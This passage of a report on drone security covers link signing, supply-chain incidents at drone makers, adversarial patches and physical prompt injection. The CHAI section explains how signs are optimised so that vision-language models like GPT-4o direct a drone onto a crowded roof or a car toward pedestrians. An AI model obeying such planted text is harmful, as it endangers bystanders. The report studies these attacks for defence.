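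This works less well if the drone has lost track of the time. PX4 saves its timestamp when the owner sets a key and when the drone shuts down properly, but most people switch a drone off by pulling out the battery. After a restart, the drone may begin with a timestamp from months ago. It could then, in principle, accept an old recording until it gets the right time from satellites or from a newer signed message.

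An attacker without the key could try guessing the 48-bit signature, which has 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible values. At 1,000 guesses a second, more than many small telemetry radios can carry, one success would take almost 9,000 years on average. During a 20-minute flight, the attacker could make 1.2 million guesses and would have about a 1 in 235 million chance of getting a false command accepted. If attackers did this to a million drones at once, the chance that at least one would accept a false command would be about 0.4%.

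MAVLink allows software to generate the key from a phrase the user types in, which may make the key easier to guess. An attacker who has recorded a signed message can try common phrases until one produces the right signature, without sending the drone anything. A randomly generated key removes this danger.

### What signing leaves open

Anyone within range can still read the drone's position, commands and planned route, because signing does not encrypt them. This could matter to the recipient of a medical delivery or to a police force. Signing also does not prevent jamming. PX4 accepts a few kinds of unsigned message, including the regular signals that show a device is present, because some equipment cannot sign. It accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft only on a connection set up for a traffic receiver, since an attacker could otherwise report a fake aircraft and make the drone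 avoid it.

Managing the keys is harder. A PX4 drone without a key accepts the first one anyone sends it, so a stranger who sends a key before the owner does could lock the owner out. The owner would then have to remove the key from the drone's memory card by hand. PX4 therefore advises setting the key over a USB cable before using the drone on an untrusted link. Even then, the key stays on the memory card, where anyone who picks up the drone can read it.

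If a delivery company uses one key for 200 drones and one of them comes down in a stranger's garden, anyone who takes its memory card can sign commands that the other 199 will accept. PX4 has no automatic way to replace keys and blocks key changes while a drone is armed (ready to fly), so the company has to land the whole fleet and give each drone a new key.

If every drone had its own key, a leaked key would expose only one drone. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* describes how its ground station program, Mission Planner, keeps a list of keys and uses the right one for each connection. The computer that stores the list then becomes a more valuable target. Even with separate keys, a valid signature shows only that the sender has the drone's key, not which device sent the message. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that the autopilot, ground station, companion computer and camera all share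 a key, so any device that has it can sign as any other.

### Why operators leave it off

Turning on message signing can cut off an older camera or ground station, because the MAVLink standard requires software that does not support signing to discard signed messages. ArduPilot's signing also does not protect connections that use MAVLink 1. These problems should shrink as owners replace old equipment, and since version 1.17, PX4 has used MAVLink 1 only when an owner chooses it. Until then, an encrypted radio or VPN can protect the link without changing the messages.

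Signing adds only 13 bytes to each message. A message with 9 bytes of content grows from 21 bytes to 34, which may matter on a slow radio, but the largest messages grow by only 5%. Added size is a better argument against some stronger schemes. Public-key signatures would let each device keep its own private key, so losing one drone would not expose the others. In the forum thread *Post-quantum authentication for MAVLink C2*, a developer proposed signatures of this type that could also withstand quantum computers. Another participant replied that adding about 4 kilobytes to every message was untenable for most uses, since it is around 14 times the size of the largest MAVLink message. Using such signatures only for rare, important commands, or to agree on a temporary key at the start of a flight, would add much less data.

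In *Message Signing In PX4*, a thread on the project's forum, a user named John asked whether PX4 aimed to add signing and noted that one proposal had been open since 2021. Dagar, a developer, replied that it would be better to encrypt the connection. Dagar was right about the technology. Encryption with authentication hides the content, blocks false commands and protects other traffic on the same link. Its standard methods have also had far more scrutiny than PX4's signing code, which has never had an independent audit. But this advice protects only the drones whose builders follow it, whereas signing comes with the autopilot, and a manufacturer could set a random key in the factory.

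### When the drone attacks the ground station

Signing and encryption are designed to stop attackers who are outside the system. Security researcher Nick Aleks (2026) examined what happens when the attacker already controls one of the drones. At a PX4 developers' conference in Prague on 9 October, Aleks presented an audit of six widely used programs that run ground stations or connect other software to drones, including QGroundControl and Mission Planner. All six placed too much trust in what the drone sent them. Aleks reported 14 findings, including two complete attacks that let an infected drone run code on the operator's computer.

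A ground station constantly receives data from its drones, such as status reports, lists of settings and files. Its programmers may have checked carefully for transmission errors without considering that an attacker might control the drone. If the ground station's software mishandles a malformed item, the attacker may be able to take over the computer it runs on. Signatures don't prevent this because the infected drone has the signing key, and an encrypted link still delivers the harmful data.

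The ground station is more valuable to an attacker than the drone because it holds the mission data and often the keys, and it can command other drones and sometimes replace their firmware. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station*, a short account of the talk, that an infected drone could also attack other drones directly, since they already trust one another. These are a researcher's findings, and there is no public report of criminals or armed forces using them.

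The danger grows with the size of the fleet. Suppose each drone independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. With 500 drones, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If the ground station checks its input properly, the attacker will probably take only that drone, but if it accepts input from any drone in the fleet without checking, the attacker could take all 500. The 0.1% figure is invented, and real drones running the same software would not fail independently, but operators of a large fleet clearly have to plan for a compromised drone.

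A ground station should treat every message from a drone as untrusted, even when the signature is valid. It should check the length and content of everything it receives, and never run anything a drone supplies. It should also refuse to pass commands from one drone to another unless the mission requires it. On the aircraft, PX4 version 1.17 blocks file requests for anything outside the permitted folders, and PX4's developers have added a test that feeds the software malformed messages. Operators can reduce the damage further by running the ground station under an account with few privileges, and by keeping the tools and passwords for firmware updates on a separate computer that never connects to a drone in flight.

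## Compromised updates and vendor servers

If a drone maker can update every drone it has sold, an attacker can reach those drones by placing one malicious file on the update server, and customers will install it themselves. This is a supply-chain attack, which targets a supplier to reach its customers through products or updates they trust. In 2026 attackers hit two makers of drone equipment, and one of the attacks led Germany's armed forces to ground their drones.

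### The path of an update

Developers write the source code for an update on their computers and combine their changes in a shared repository. A build computer turns the code into the firmware file that the drone will run. The manufacturer may sign this file before copying it to an update server. The customer's ground station finds the server through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as example.com into a numerical address. The ground station then downloads the file and passes it to the autopilot, where a small program called the bootloader starts the new firmware.

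An encrypted connection protects an update only while it downloads. The server presents a certificate, which a certificate authority issues to whoever controls the domain name. A valid certificate shows that the ground station has reached a server belonging to that person or organisation and that nobody has altered the file in transit, but not how the file got onto the server.

Vendors often publish a download's checksum, usually a SHA-256 hash, next to the file, so an attacker who can replace the file can also replace the checksum. JetKVM, a device for controlling a computer remotely, had this weakness before version 0.5.4. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-32294 JetKVM insufficient firmware verification*, an attacker with control of the update server could change the firmware and its hash together, and the altered firmware would still pass the check.

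For a digital signature, the manufacturer keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the product. In RSA, a common method, the public key is a pair of numbers, n and e, and the private key is a number d. If h is the file's hash, the manufacturer calculates the signature s, and the drone checks it:

s = hᵈ mod n

sᵉ mod n = h

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. If n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a file with the hash 4 gets the signature 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, and the drone calculates 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches. Anyone could find this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but a real n has more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor it in a reasonable time.

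Unlike MAVLink's shared key, the public key on the drone cannot sign anything, so stealing a drone does not help an attacker forge an update. But a valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed this exact file, and the file may still be harmful.

Verified start-up repeats the signature check whenever the drone is switched on. The bootloader holds the public key in protected memory and runs only firmware with a valid signature. This helps when an attacker bypasses the update server, for example by using a compromised ground station to write firmware over USB. ArduPilot offers verified start-up as an option, but many owners of open-source autopilots don't use it because they want to load their own firmware.

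The table shows which checks would stop a malicious firmware file if the signing key is not on the update server and the drone already has the right public key.

| What the attacker controls | Encrypted connection | Checksum on the same site | Digital signature | Verified start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's Wi-Fi | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| The vendor's web domain | Fails | Fails | Stops it | Stops it |
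| The update server | Fails | Fails | Stops it | Stops it |
| The update server and the signing key | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The source code or build computer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

All four checks fail when an attacker tampers with the source code, because the manufacturer then signs and publishes the attacker's code. In July 2025 a hacker added unapproved code, including commands meant to wipe data, to the public repository of Amazon's AI coding agent. The commands were defective, according to a news digest by Austria's CERT.at. Malicious add-ons for agents, covered later, exploit the same trust in suppliers.

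Attackers can also return after a clean-up. In June 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub took 73 Microsoft-related repositories offline because of a worm, malware that spreads itself between systems. The infection seems to have centred on a package with over 400,000 downloads a month, which attackers had already compromised in May. Kershaw (2026) thinks it likely that nobody had properly disabled the credentials stolen in May. After an intrusion, a vendor therefore has to replace every password and key the attacker might have copied, including signing keys.

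### The malicious file at Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, a Munich company, makes reconnaissance drones for customers including the German, Spanish and Dutch armed forces, and has supplied Ukraine for several years. In late October 2026 it found intruders active in its corporate network. The Financial Times and Der Spiegel reported that the intruders had placed a malicious file on the server that distributes updates for QBase, the company's ground software, which operators use to plan missions, monitor flights and process what the drones record. *Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian security site SecurityLab, combines those articles with the company's statement of 12 November.

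According to Kommersant's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), a file disguised as an official update reached servers belonging to the German armed forces and other customers of the drone maker Quantum Systems, where a check exposed it. The armed forces stopped flying all their Quantum Systems drones, including the Vector, which they call the Falke. The Financial Times reported that the restrictions kept the company out of a recent military exercise. On 13 November the company told Reuters that the flights had resumed. No other customer had suspended flights.

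Nobody has confirmed that the aircraft themselves were infected. It is unclear how many customers installed the file or whether the attackers got into their networks. *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays the company's assurance that there is "no risk" after a failed attack. Outsiders could not check this in mid-November because the company had not explained how the intruders got in or how the malware worked. Customers also had no public technical details to help them search their own computers for it.

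The attack could also have been dangerous without reaching the aircraft. Drones take commands from their ground station, so malware in QBase might be able to alter missions or copy reconnaissance data while the aircraft ran genuine firmware. Verified start-up on the drone would not detect this.

It is not publicly known whether QBase checks signatures on its updates, or whether any customers ran the malware. If QBase checks signatures and the signing key was stored elsewhere, the file could have reached customers' servers without any computer running it. Some customers may have run it if QBase does not check signatures or if the attackers had the key.

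Germany's military counter-intelligence service, its domestic intelligence agency and its federal cybersecurity office joined the investigation. dpa's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* (2026) reports that a public prosecutor general is also investigating. The authorities had not identified the attackers by mid-November. A ban on foreign-made drones, covered later, would not have protected the German armed forces from this attack because their supplier was German.

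The attackers put a whole fleet out of service without, as far as anyone knows, touching an aircraft. An earlier attack on the Russian developers of "1001", firmware that adapts consumer drones for military use, caused similar disruption. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that hackers broke into the servers that deliver the firmware, displayed false messages on operators' terminals and disabled the system. The developers said the firmware was intact, but operators were still advised to disconnect their terminals.

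Attackers have had more success with other kinds of software. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) describes a November attack on cPGuard, a security product for web servers. The attackers used its updates to install a backdoor, a hidden way back in, on customers' servers.

### The hijacked domain at CubePilot

The Australian company CubePilot makes autopilots and navigation hardware for uses such as surveying, search and rescue, farming and defence. On 24 July 2026 an attacker took control of the DNS settings for its domain, cubepilot.org, according to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026). DNS settings determine which server a visitor reaches, so the attacker could send CubePilot's customers to another server without breaking into the company's own.

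The attacker also obtained valid certificates for every subdomain, including those of the forum and the customer portal. A certificate authority typically checks that an applicant controls a domain by asking them to put a particular value on the website or in the DNS settings, and the attacker could do either. Browsers therefore showed a secure connection with no warning (Antipov, 2026, *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot*).

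CubePilot regained the domain the same day, revoked the certificates and reported the attack to the authorities. It also took its forum, documentation and several other services offline. Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of “security incident”* (2026) reports that chief executive Philip Rowse warned customers not to log in to any CubePilot service. The company later told users to change any password they had entered on 24 July and to confirm payment requests by phone.

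CubePilot also warned customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July, and said it considered earlier downloads safe. The warning probably included the second day because computers store DNS answers for a while, so some customers may have kept reaching the attacker's server after the company recovered the domain. Revoking the certificates would not have protected all of these customers, since many programs don't check whether a certificate has been revoked.

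As of 31 July, CubePilot was still checking the firmware and had not confirmed any tampering. No result appears to have been made public since. Even if CubePilot's own copies are intact, some customers might have downloaded a tampered file, because the attacker could have offered one from another server, perhaps only to selected visitors. Customers who kept a file they downloaded during those two days could compare its hash with that of the original.

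CubePilot's customers could have checked their downloads themselves with signed firmware and a trusted copy of the public key. Customers who got their firmware from the ArduPilot project's server did not depend on cubepilot.org for it.

Attackers can also redirect downloads from the customer's side. In November 2025 The Hacker News described EdgeStepper, a tool that the PlushDaemon group used to reroute DNS queries and deliver malware through software updates. An update program that requires a valid certificate should resist this, because controlling one customer's DNS answers is generally not enough to get a certificate for the vendor's domain. At CubePilot the attacker controlled the domain, so the certificate offered no protection.

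### One login for 7,000 robot vacuums

Many vendors' servers also relay commands and collect data, and a mistake in their permissions can expose thousands of devices. In early 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new Romo, a robot vacuum made by the drone manufacturer DJI, with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to study the machine. When the resulting app contacted DJI's servers, roughly 7,000 vacuums responded.

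The Verge first reported the flaw in DJI's Romo robot vacuums. According to the passage quoted in exde601e's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026), the vacuums send data every three seconds, including their serial numbers and the rooms they are cleaning. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reports that the credentials for Azdoufal's own vacuum also gave access to live camera feeds, microphone audio and floor maps from other vacuums in 24 countries.

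Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data* attributes the problem to the permission controls on DJI's servers rather than the vacuums' hardware. The servers checked that Azdoufal had valid credentials (authentication) but did not restrict those credentials to one vacuum (authorisation). Encryption and signed firmware would not have helped, because Azdoufal had a legitimate connection and changed no software on the vacuums.

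DJI said it had found the flaw itself in late January and was already fixing it. But DroneXL (2026) reports that the company had not applied its first patch to all its servers. Shortly after a spokesperson told The Verge that DJI had fixed the flaw, Azdoufal showed the journalist thousands of vacuums still sending data. DJI later fixed this flaw, but in mid-February another still let Azdoufal view his own vacuum's camera without its security code.

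Azdoufal reported the flaw and did not exploit it, and there is no evidence that it affected DJI's drones. But drone operators that command a whole fleet through one server could make the same mistake. One security advantage of central servers is that the vendor can protect every device at once by fixing the server, without waiting for thousands of owners to install an update.

### Separate keys, staged rollouts and rollback

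A vendor can make a stolen update server much less useful by keeping the signing key elsewhere, ideally in a hardware device that signs files but never reveals the key. It can also require signatures from two of three people. If each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that an attacker gets at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

This is about one thirty-fourth of the risk with a single key. Most of the benefit disappears if all three people keep their keys on the same office network, because one intrusion could then expose all three keys.

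If a vendor signs its ground software and firmware with different keys, a thief who steals one key can't sign both. The vendor can also keep a master key offline and use it only to replace the others. After a theft, the vendor uses the master key to sign an instruction for drones to reject the stolen key, but a drone that has been in storage for a year will accept that key until it receives the instruction.

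None of this protects against tampered source code, because the signers see only the finished file and cannot easily tell what it does. Building the file from the same source on two separate computers and comparing the results reveals tampering with either computer, but not a malicious change to the source, which another developer has to catch in review.

In a staged rollout, the vendor sends an update to a small share of devices first and waits before sending it to the rest. Suppose the vendor's fleet has 100,000 drones, and a faulty update causes a crash on one flight in 1,000. If the first stage covers 1,000 drones and each makes three flights, the chance of at least one crash in those 3,000 flights is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If someone connected the crash with the update, the vendor would have a good chance of stopping the rollout before it reached the other 99,000 drones.

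Staged rollouts work less well against deliberate attacks. Malware can stay inactive until a chosen date after the rollout ends. An attacker who controls the update server may also be able to ignore the schedule and offer the file to everyone at once. The vendor can prevent this by setting the schedule in a signed message that the server cannot alter.

Customers can test an update on one spare drone before updating the others. PX4 version 1.18 includes tools that install firmware on a real autopilot, check its identity and fly a complete simulated mission. Such tests are useful even when the update is genuine. In version 1.18, for example, the autopilot now hands over control based on how fast the pilot moves a stick instead of how far. A pilot who hadn't read the release notes might first discover this in an emergency.

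Rollback restores an earlier version when an update goes wrong. Some devices keep the old firmware in a second part of their memory and switch back to it automatically if the new version fails to start properly. This works well for faults, but it may not remove an attacker who has also infected the ground station or stolen its passwords.

Attackers can also use rollback, because an old version with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature. An attacker may be able to reinstall it and exploit the flaw. Devices can prevent this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. But if the minimum rises as soon as a new version is installed, the owner can't go back when that version turns out to be faulty. To keep that option open, the vendor can raise the minimum only after the new version has proved reliable, or it can sign the old code again under a higher number. Waiting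 gives attackers longer to exploit the old vulnerability, and so does re-releasing the old code unless the vendor fixes the flaw first.

### How fast to install an update

Fast updates close security holes sooner, but they also spread a malicious file sooner. Suppose a fleet has 100,000 drones and attackers use a security hole to compromise 0.1% of the unpatched ones each day. If the vendor updates the fleet evenly over one day, the average drone waits half a day and attackers compromise about 50. If the rollout takes ten days, the average wait is five days and they compromise about 500.

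Now suppose the update is malicious, and the vendor notices and stops it after one day. By then the one-day rollout would have reached all 100,000 drones, and the ten-day rollout only 10,000. The slow rollout loses 450 more drones than the fast one when the update is genuine, but saves 90,000 when it is malicious. The expected losses are equal if 450 / 90,000, or one update in 200, is malicious. Malicious updates from established vendors are probably much rarer than that, so on these invented figures the vendor should update quickly.

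Whether a slow rollout is better depends on how actively attackers are exploiting the vulnerability. If nobody is exploiting it, waiting does little harm and the slow rollout is better. If attackers compromise 1% of unpatched drones a day, the slow rollout makes sense only if at least about one update in 20 is malicious. The calculation counts every compromised drone equally, though 100,000 drones failing on the same afternoon could do far more harm than the same number failing separately over several years. This favours slower rollouts for large fleets that fly over people.

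Releasing a fix to a few drones first can also put the others at greater risk. Attackers can compare the old and new files to find out what the vendor repaired, then target drones that haven't been updated. For a serious flaw, the vendor therefore has reason to test the fix privately, then release it to all drones within a short time. The vendor should still require all the usual signatures, because an attacker with access to the update server might label a malicious file as an urgent fix.

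Drone operators can stop using their equipment while they test an update, which hospitals and banks often cannot do. Grounding a survey drone for two days may only delay some work, but it is harder to justify grounding one that delivers blood. An attacker who can repeatedly raise doubts about the updates can also keep the fleet grounded.

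## Signs and images that mislead a drone's vision

An attacker can also mislead a drone by putting something in front of its camera. This takes no transmitter, stolen password or access to the manufacturer's servers. Signed commands and firmware don't prevent it, because the camera and software are both genuine.

The kind of image that can mislead a drone depends on the software that processes its camera feed. Many drones use a detector, a neural network that finds objects in an image and labels them, for example as cars or people. A printed pattern can make the detector miss an object or mislabel it. Some experimental drones use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input and answers in text, for instance by naming the safer of two rooftops. Such a model can also interpret text that appears in an image, so an attacker can try to give it instructions on an ordinary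 sign.

### Patterns that hide objects from a detector

Many detectors give each part of an image an objectness score, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object, and ignore anything that scores below a threshold. An attacker can hide a car with an adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to lower the car's score below that threshold. To design the patch, the attacker adds a pattern to photographs of cars, runs the detector on them, and calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change to lower the score. After many small changes, the pattern may strongly affect the detector but look like a meaningless patchwork of colours to a person.

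Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, designed patches against YOLOv3, an older detector that they had trained to find cars from above. For a pattern P, they minimised

L(P) = S(P) + δ·N(P) + γ·T(P)

Here S is the highest objectness score in the image, N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and T is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The constants δ and γ weight the two penalties, which are included because the pattern has to still work once printed.

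On stored photographs, strips placed around a car reduced its objectness score by 86% on average, and a patch on its roof reduced it by 73%. The patch did better outdoors, in results that Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. For cars filmed from about 40 metres above a street, the patch reduced the score by 66–80% and the strips reduced it by 25–57%. In a car park filmed from a drone at 60 metres, the patch reduced the score by 25–79%, depending on the car and the light.

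Software puts the strips in exactly the right place on a stored photograph, but on a real street they may be slightly crooked or partly hidden. The car can also drive away from them, whereas a patch on its roof moves with it. Distance also removes detail. If a camera captures an area of ground 84 metres wide, and the software shrinks each image to 640 pixels across before running the detector, each pixel covers about 13 centimetres. A poster 1.2 metres wide is then only nine pixels across, and any detail smaller than a pixel is lost.

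Most of the optimised roof patch's effect came from covering the roof, not from the patch's design. On the stored photographs, the patch cut the detector's accuracy score from 56% to 6%, but a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20%. Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker had a complete copy of the detector, which an outsider may not have.

### An umbrella that draws drones closer

The best recent physical test used a different kind of vision software. A tracker follows one target, usually a person whom the user has selected on the screen, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box around that person the same size. If the person's height is H and the distance is d, the height of the box in the image is

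h = kH / d

where k depends on the camera. Now suppose a printed pattern makes the tracker follow a region only a fraction r as tall as the person. The box shrinks, as it would if the person were walking away, and the drone flies forward until the box is its old size again. If it started at distance d₀, it stops at r·d₀. A pattern that halves the box draws a drone from 12 metres to 6.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed such patterns on umbrellas, which a person on the ground can easily point at a drone. They tested them on three commercial drones whose tracking software they had not seen, with ten flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%. It never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, two very light drones that follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60%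 and 80% of flights. With only ten flights per drone, a 60% result could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%.

Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern resembled a standing person, so the trackers may have switched from the real person to the smaller printed one. In a separate test on trackers whose workings the researchers fully knew, two patterns kept shrinking the box as the drone approached and brought the drone within half a metre every time. In that test, an experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, instead of flying it, until the box regained its original size.

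Checking whether the tracked object behaves consistently over time did poorly as a defence against an adaptive attack. On recorded video, one such check raised the alarm in 61% of cases with the basic patterns, but in under 3% after Xie and colleagues redesigned the patterns to evade it. Another check caught 52% of the redesigned attacks, but it also gave a false alarm in 66% of cases with an ordinary umbrella.

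The attacker in this test has to be the person the drone is following, which limits the danger to the public. That person could be a suspect trying to capture a police drone, or someone trying to stop a stalker's drone. The risk to bystanders comes mainly from the drone crashing.

### How a sign becomes a command

A drone with a vision-language model adds a step between seeing and acting. The model receives the developer's written instructions p and a camera image I, and produces a text answer

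y = f(p, I)

which ordinary control software then carries out. If the answer is "left", the drone lands on the left roof. An attacker who changes the answer doesn't need to touch the control software. This is prompt injection through the camera; the next section covers the version that uses text in emails and web pages.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studies how to make signs that reliably mislead a model. Simply writing an order on a sign often failed. In one driving scene, a sign telling the car to proceed had no effect, but the same word in different colours made the model drive on towards pedestrians.

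Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see inside the model but can send it test images and read its answers. The attacker also knows the drone's task and the developer's instructions, and has pictures of the general scene, though not the exact image the drone will capture. Knowing the instructions is the most demanding of these assumptions, but they argue that product documentation often discloses the instructions or that they leak. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) investigates an attack that would not depend on the user's request or the task, which would make knowing the instructions less important.

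The design problem is to choose the words w and the appearance a together:

maximise over w and a: Σᵢ 1[ f(p, Iᵢ with sign (w, a)) = tᵢ ]

The sum runs over a set of images of the scene. The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the attacker's intended answer tᵢ and 0 otherwise. A second language model first proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. A search program then tries combinations of phrases and colours, keeps the most successful ones, and samples more like them.

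A sign's wording and colours both affect whether the attack works, but the wording matters more. In the landing task with OpenAI's GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded in 6% of attempts, while signs with well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded in 26%. The full method, which combines well-chosen words with optimised colours, succeeded in 73%.

Designing a sign with many images makes it work from many views. In the landing task, a sign designed for a single image had an 84% success rate on that image but only 48% on new images. A sign designed for many views had a 73% success rate on the images used to design it and 71% on new ones. An attacker who can't predict a drone's exact approach would therefore choose the sign designed for many views.

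### What the signs achieved

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. In the landing task, the sign had to send a drone to a crowded roof instead of an empty one. In the driving task, it had to change a car's decision, for example from braking to driving on. In the tracking task, a sign on a civilian car had to make a drone mistake that car for the police car it was searching for. The last task used a small physical robotic vehicle. Another vehicle blocked its way, and a printed sign told it to go ahead.

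The table gives the study's headline figures, followed by the share of new images in which each model gave the attacker's intended answer.

| Task | Headline success rate | GPT-4o without / with sign | InternVL without / with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial tracking | 95.5% | 0% / 91% | 15% / 67% |
| Driving | 81.8% | 2% / 82% | 33% / 51% |
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 0% / 71% | 22% / 52% |
| Robotic vehicle, sign on the obstacle | at least 87% | 4% / 88% | 17% / 54% |

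The 95.5% for tracking appears in the paper's introduction, but the highest figure in its detailed results is 92.5%. InternVL's figures also include dangerous answers that the attack didn't cause. The model gave the dangerous answer for a third of the driving images when they contained no sign, so adding the sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points.

GPT-4o performed the tasks much better than InternVL but was also much easier to mislead, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading. In the robot test, its output identified the obstacle and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but still directed the vehicle forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. Signs in Spanish, Chinese and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving task, so people nearby may not understand a sign that the model can read. Simulated rain made little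 difference to the attacks' success rate against GPT-4o in the landing task, but reduced it from 91% to 80% in the tracking task.

A conventional adversarial patch did much worse. It sent the drone to the wrong roof in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in only 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested the patches on a third model, LLaVA, but a readable sign is clearly more practical for an attacker than a pattern that fills most of the drone's view.

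### How close the tests are to real drones

The CHAI study used simulator images for the landing and tracking tasks and a public collection of street photographs for the driving task, and no real drone flew. In the robot test, the researchers scored the model's answers to photographs of the printed signs, so the success rates measure wrong commands, not collisions.

One part of the study did include movement. In a simulated city, a drone chose between landing on a clear roof and one covered with debris, and its view changed as it flew. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but landed on the debris in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign on it. The attack can therefore still work when height, angle and light change, at least in one simulated city.

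The driving and tracking programs are research systems, and the autopilots described earlier can fly a route without a language model. A drone would also be safer if it used a language model only to describe what it sees, and not to choose where to land. The CHAI results are therefore a warning about a design that developers are considering, but they are a poor estimate of the risk from a delivery drone flying today.

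GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced them. It is not yet clear whether the newer models resist misleading signs better. Better reasoning could help a model notice that a sign makes no sense on a crowded roof, and developers can train models to distrust text in images. But GPT-4o's results show that a model can become better at its task without becoming harder to mislead. Researchers were still measuring the problem in 2026, for example in smart glasses (*Devil in the Lens*) and robot arms (*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*).

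### Which signs a drone should obey

Burbano and colleagues suggest, but did not test, three kinds of defence: filters that detect instructions in the image or the model's answer, training the model to resist misleading signs, and methods that guarantee a correct answer when an attacker controls only a small part of the image.

They reject two simpler defences for use in public places. One is to accept instructions only from authenticated people. This works in a home with known residents, but a drone in a disaster zone may need to respond to a rescuer it has never encountered. The other is to remove or ignore all text in the image. A self-driving car would then miss a road worker's handwritten sign, and a drone looking for a police car could not identify it by the word on its door.

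*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) looks for ways to reduce these attacks and calls the problem trust boundary confusion. One of its examples is a stop sign with a sticker instructing a driving system to turn right. The system has to obey the sign and ignore the sticker, even though both come from strangers.

Developers could reduce the danger by letting signs make a drone more cautious but never less, so a sign could stop a landing but not authorize one on a crowded roof. This would block the landing attack if a separate detector checked the roof for people, and the attacker would then have to deceive two different systems. A prankster could still turn away deliveries with a "no landing" sign, but that does much less harm than a crash. The rule would not help in the tracking task, where the text on the car helps identify it. Independent safety monitors, covered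 later, apply the same idea to the whole flight.

### Flying without a radio link

Onboard autonomy makes a drone less vulnerable to jamming and can also remove one of the main ways to attack it. A drone that completes its whole mission alone needs no command link, so an attacker has no link to hijack. Sharifi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodday and colleagues found that a drone's Wi-Fi link was protected by WEP, an encryption method that is easy to break, and showed that an attacker could inject commands. That attack would be impossible against a drone with no command receiver.

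In exchange, the drone depends entirely on its own perception. An operator watching the video might notice the drone approaching a crowded roof and send it elsewhere, but without a link nobody can correct the mistake. The exchange is also poor if the vision software runs in a data centre, because the drone then needs a network connection to interpret what it sees.

A drone could keep a receiver that accepts only one signed command, to end the mission safely. An attacker without the key couldn't issue that command, and jamming the receiver would leave the drone no worse off than one with no link. The owner would still have to protect the key and have someone watch the flight, which is some of the work autonomy was meant to save.

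Armed forces already use drones that work without a link to an operator. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya attack drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48, at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Nobody is reported to have hacked it. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts believe the drone flew without a human pilot because it had a camera but no antenna for communicating with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. Investigators also found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of the Molniya drones that struck the city. Nvidia does not sell these computers in Russia, but Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that they are available through resale markets.

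The experts think that an operator programmed the route to the gas station and that the software chose the exact target on arrival, probably propane tanks. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The drone had no link to an operator, so nobody could have corrected its course or called it off.

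*Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists, and that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. A missing antenna alone would be weak evidence of AI guidance, since a drone can fly to fixed coordinates with much older technology. The code on the drone's computer is stronger evidence, because investigators said it showed what kinds of objects the drone had learned to attack. The Ukrainian expert Vadym Kushnikov more cautiously described the system as a preprogrammed tool that its makers had trained in simulation to find specific objects.

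Such drones are still unusual. Meduza reports that until now both sides have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after a person has chosen the target. Ukraine says Russia has been testing the autonomous version in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukraine is testing its own systems in Crimea.

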